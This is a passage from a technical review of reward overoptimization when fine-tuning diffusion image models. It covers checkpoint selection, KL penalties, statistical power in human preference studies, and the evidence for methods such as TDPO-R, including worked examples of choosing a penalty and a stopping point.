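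The prompts used to check diversity also matter. In the text-rendering run with a coefficient of 2, diversity fell to half the base model's on the text prompts but only to 89% of it on DrawBench, so a check on general prompts would have missed most of the loss.

A KL budget limits how far fine-tuning moves the model from the base model, whether the change is an improvement or a fault. A model can use up the budget by learning to generate the correct number of objects, or stay well within it while adding a visible artefact to every image. Tracking the KL takes one extra forward pass of the base network per measured step.

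People can judge quality directly, but small studies have little statistical power. *GRPO-Guard* had evaluators compare 100 pairs of images for each of two tasks. If people prefer one checkpoint 55% of the time, a test with 100 pairs has about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 pairs. Human comparisons are therefore best kept for a few checkpoints shortlisted using automatic scores. The evaluators should also see images from several seeds side by side, so they can notice a loss of variety.

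### The best of many checkpoints

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score biases that score upward. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and a developer scores 100 separate images from each. If the scores of individual images have a standard deviation of 1, each checkpoint's average has a standard error of 0.1. The highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 0.19 points better than it is.

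Using the same prompts and seeds for every checkpoint reduces this error, because some of the random variation is then the same for all of them. The developer should still score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and seeds. A reward used to choose the checkpoint is no longer held out, so the final evaluation needs a different reward.

A rule that stops at the first fall in a held-out score may instead stop too early. If the true score rises by half a standard error between checkpoints, the measured score still falls more than a third of the time. *GRPO-Guard* also says that early stopping may leave the model under-optimized, but does not test this. When storage is cheap, a developer can easily avoid this risk by training past an apparent peak and returning to the earlier checkpoint if the score does not recover. This uses some extra computation.

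### What published systems did

| Work | Checkpoint evaluated | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Last one before visible deterioration, for the sample images | By eye |
| DRaFT | After 2,000 or 10,000 steps | Fixed budget |
| ReFL, as rerun by Clark and colleagues on HPSv2 | After 10,000 steps | Fixed budget |
| GARDO | After 2,000 steps on GenEval, 600 and 1,400 on text | Fixed budget |
| DDRL, text rendering | Checkpoints with similar text accuracy | Matched reward |
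| Passaro and colleagues | First to reach a reward threshold | Stated rule |

Black and colleagues chose their checkpoints by eye because they knew of no general method for preventing overoptimization. Zhang and colleagues report that AlignProp, a backpropagation method, also relied on inspecting images during training, and they object that this does not scale. Choosing by eye is also hard to reproduce, and someone who knows which method made the images may judge one method more leniently than another.

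A fixed budget is reproducible, but it can hide the same kind of judgement. Clark and colleagues saw their runs with an aesthetic reward improve at first and then collapse to very similar images. Anyone who has seen this will tend to choose a budget that ends before the collapse, and the published step count does not show how many longer runs they tried first.

Passaro and colleagues have the clearest rule. They train every configuration with three seeds and count it as reaching a threshold only if all three seeds do. This makes a lucky result less likely, but does not remove chance. On text rendering, coefficients of 2, 4 and 5 reached 0.96 but 3 did not, which is hard to explain by the strength of the penalty. Widely spaced checkpoints also make it harder to compare models at the same score. The *Reward Score Matching* run jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between two checkpoints, so Passaro and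 colleagues had to evaluate it at 0.94 and compare it with models at 0.95.

*GRPO-Guard* tracked PickScore while training on GenEval and text rendering, but its supplement gives no rule for when a fall in that score should end the run. Zhu and colleagues used early DiffusionNFT and AWM checkpoints, which is fairer to those methods than using collapsed models but makes the result depend on which checkpoints they chose.

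*Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) stops updating partway through the denoising process. The method predicts the finished image at each step, scores the prediction, and ends the updates once the score stops improving from one step to the next. This saves computation within each image, but the stopping signal is the training reward, so it can't be used to detect errors in the scorer.

*EasyTune* (2026), a method for generating human motion, supports early stopping on a validation set. Five people rated each motion for 100 prompts and preferred the tuned models to the base models. The study compares models before and after tuning, so it does not show whether choosing a checkpoint by validation score would give the one people like best.

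### TDPO-R

Zhang and colleagues try to delay the point at which quality starts to decline. They also plot held-out scores against the proxy reward instead of the number of steps, which they call cross-reward generalization. This makes it fairer to compare fast and slow methods. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues did something similar by plotting DRaFT-1 at several iteration counts.

TDPO extends DDPO with a critic, a small five-layer network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished image. The training signal at each step is the actual reward minus this prediction. The TDPO paper describes this signal as a separate reward for each step and argues that it reduces overfitting to the final score. But subtracting a prediction that depends only on the current state mainly reduces noise and, apart from the effect of clipping, does not change the expected policy gradient. TDPO therefore has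 nearly the same optimum as DDPO, and any protection against overfitting must come from the path training takes toward that optimum.

TDPO-R adds periodic resets, giving the critic's active neurons new random weights every ten epochs. Resetting only the active neurons reduced overoptimization, while resetting the inactive ones made it worse and resetting all of them made it somewhat worse. Zhang and colleagues had expected inactive neurons to be the problem, as earlier work on reinforcement learning had found, but they conclude that active neurons overfit to early training and that inactive ones act as a regularizer. Resetting active neurons in the image model's own LoRA layers badly disrupted learning.

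"Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models" tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards and compared TDPO and TDPO-R with DDPO and AlignProp. At the same proxy reward, TDPO and TDPO-R had better held-out scores than the other two methods, including on eight animals absent from the training prompts. TDPO-R also did better than TDPO with a KL penalty.

The evidence for TDPO-R is limited. The results appear only as curves, the listed settings include only one random seed, and there are no human ratings. Two of the three main comparisons train on either HPSv2 or PickScore and test on the other, and the two scorers may share errors. The settings do not list a KL coefficient, and a stronger KL penalty might have done better. Even if the resets work as described, a developer using TDPO-R still has to decide when to stop.

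### A worked selection

In GARDO's text-rendering run, HPSv3 was 9.75 at 600 steps and 9.51 at 1,400 steps, compared with 9.70 for the untuned model. Text accuracy was four points higher at the later checkpoint. If the developer requires HPSv3 to stay at or above the untuned model's score, only the earlier checkpoint qualifies. Its margin is only 0.05, so it would be sensible to repeat the measurement before giving up the extra text accuracy.

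The GenEval runs by Passaro and colleagues can be used to choose both the penalty and the stopping point. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds for RAM on the GenEval prompts.

| Penalty coefficient | Score at stopping | Fréchet distance from base | Diversity | Relative time to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 132.9 ± 16.2 | 0.163 ± 0.021 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 117.0 ± 1.7 | 0.170 ± 0.009 | 1.00 |
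| 2 | 0.96 | 119.9 ± 2.0 | 0.174 ± 0.006 | – |
| 3 | 0.95 | 113.2 ± 2.8 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 1.30 |

Passaro and colleagues treat two results as tied if their means differ by no more than the larger standard deviation. By that standard, stopping the run with a coefficient of 2 at a score of 0.95 instead of 0.96 slightly reduces the distance from the base model but does not improve diversity. Raising the coefficient to 3 improves both but takes 30% more training time. A coefficient of 3 looks like the better choice if a score of 0.95 is enough, but a developer who needs 0.96 has to use 2, the only coefficient that reached that score on all three seeds.

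Users' prompts could change that decision. On DrawBench, the models with coefficients of 2 and 3 tie at 0.95 on both distance and diversity. The stronger penalty is worth the extra time for a model that will mostly generate the kinds of scenes in GenEval, but there is little evidence that it helps with general prompts.
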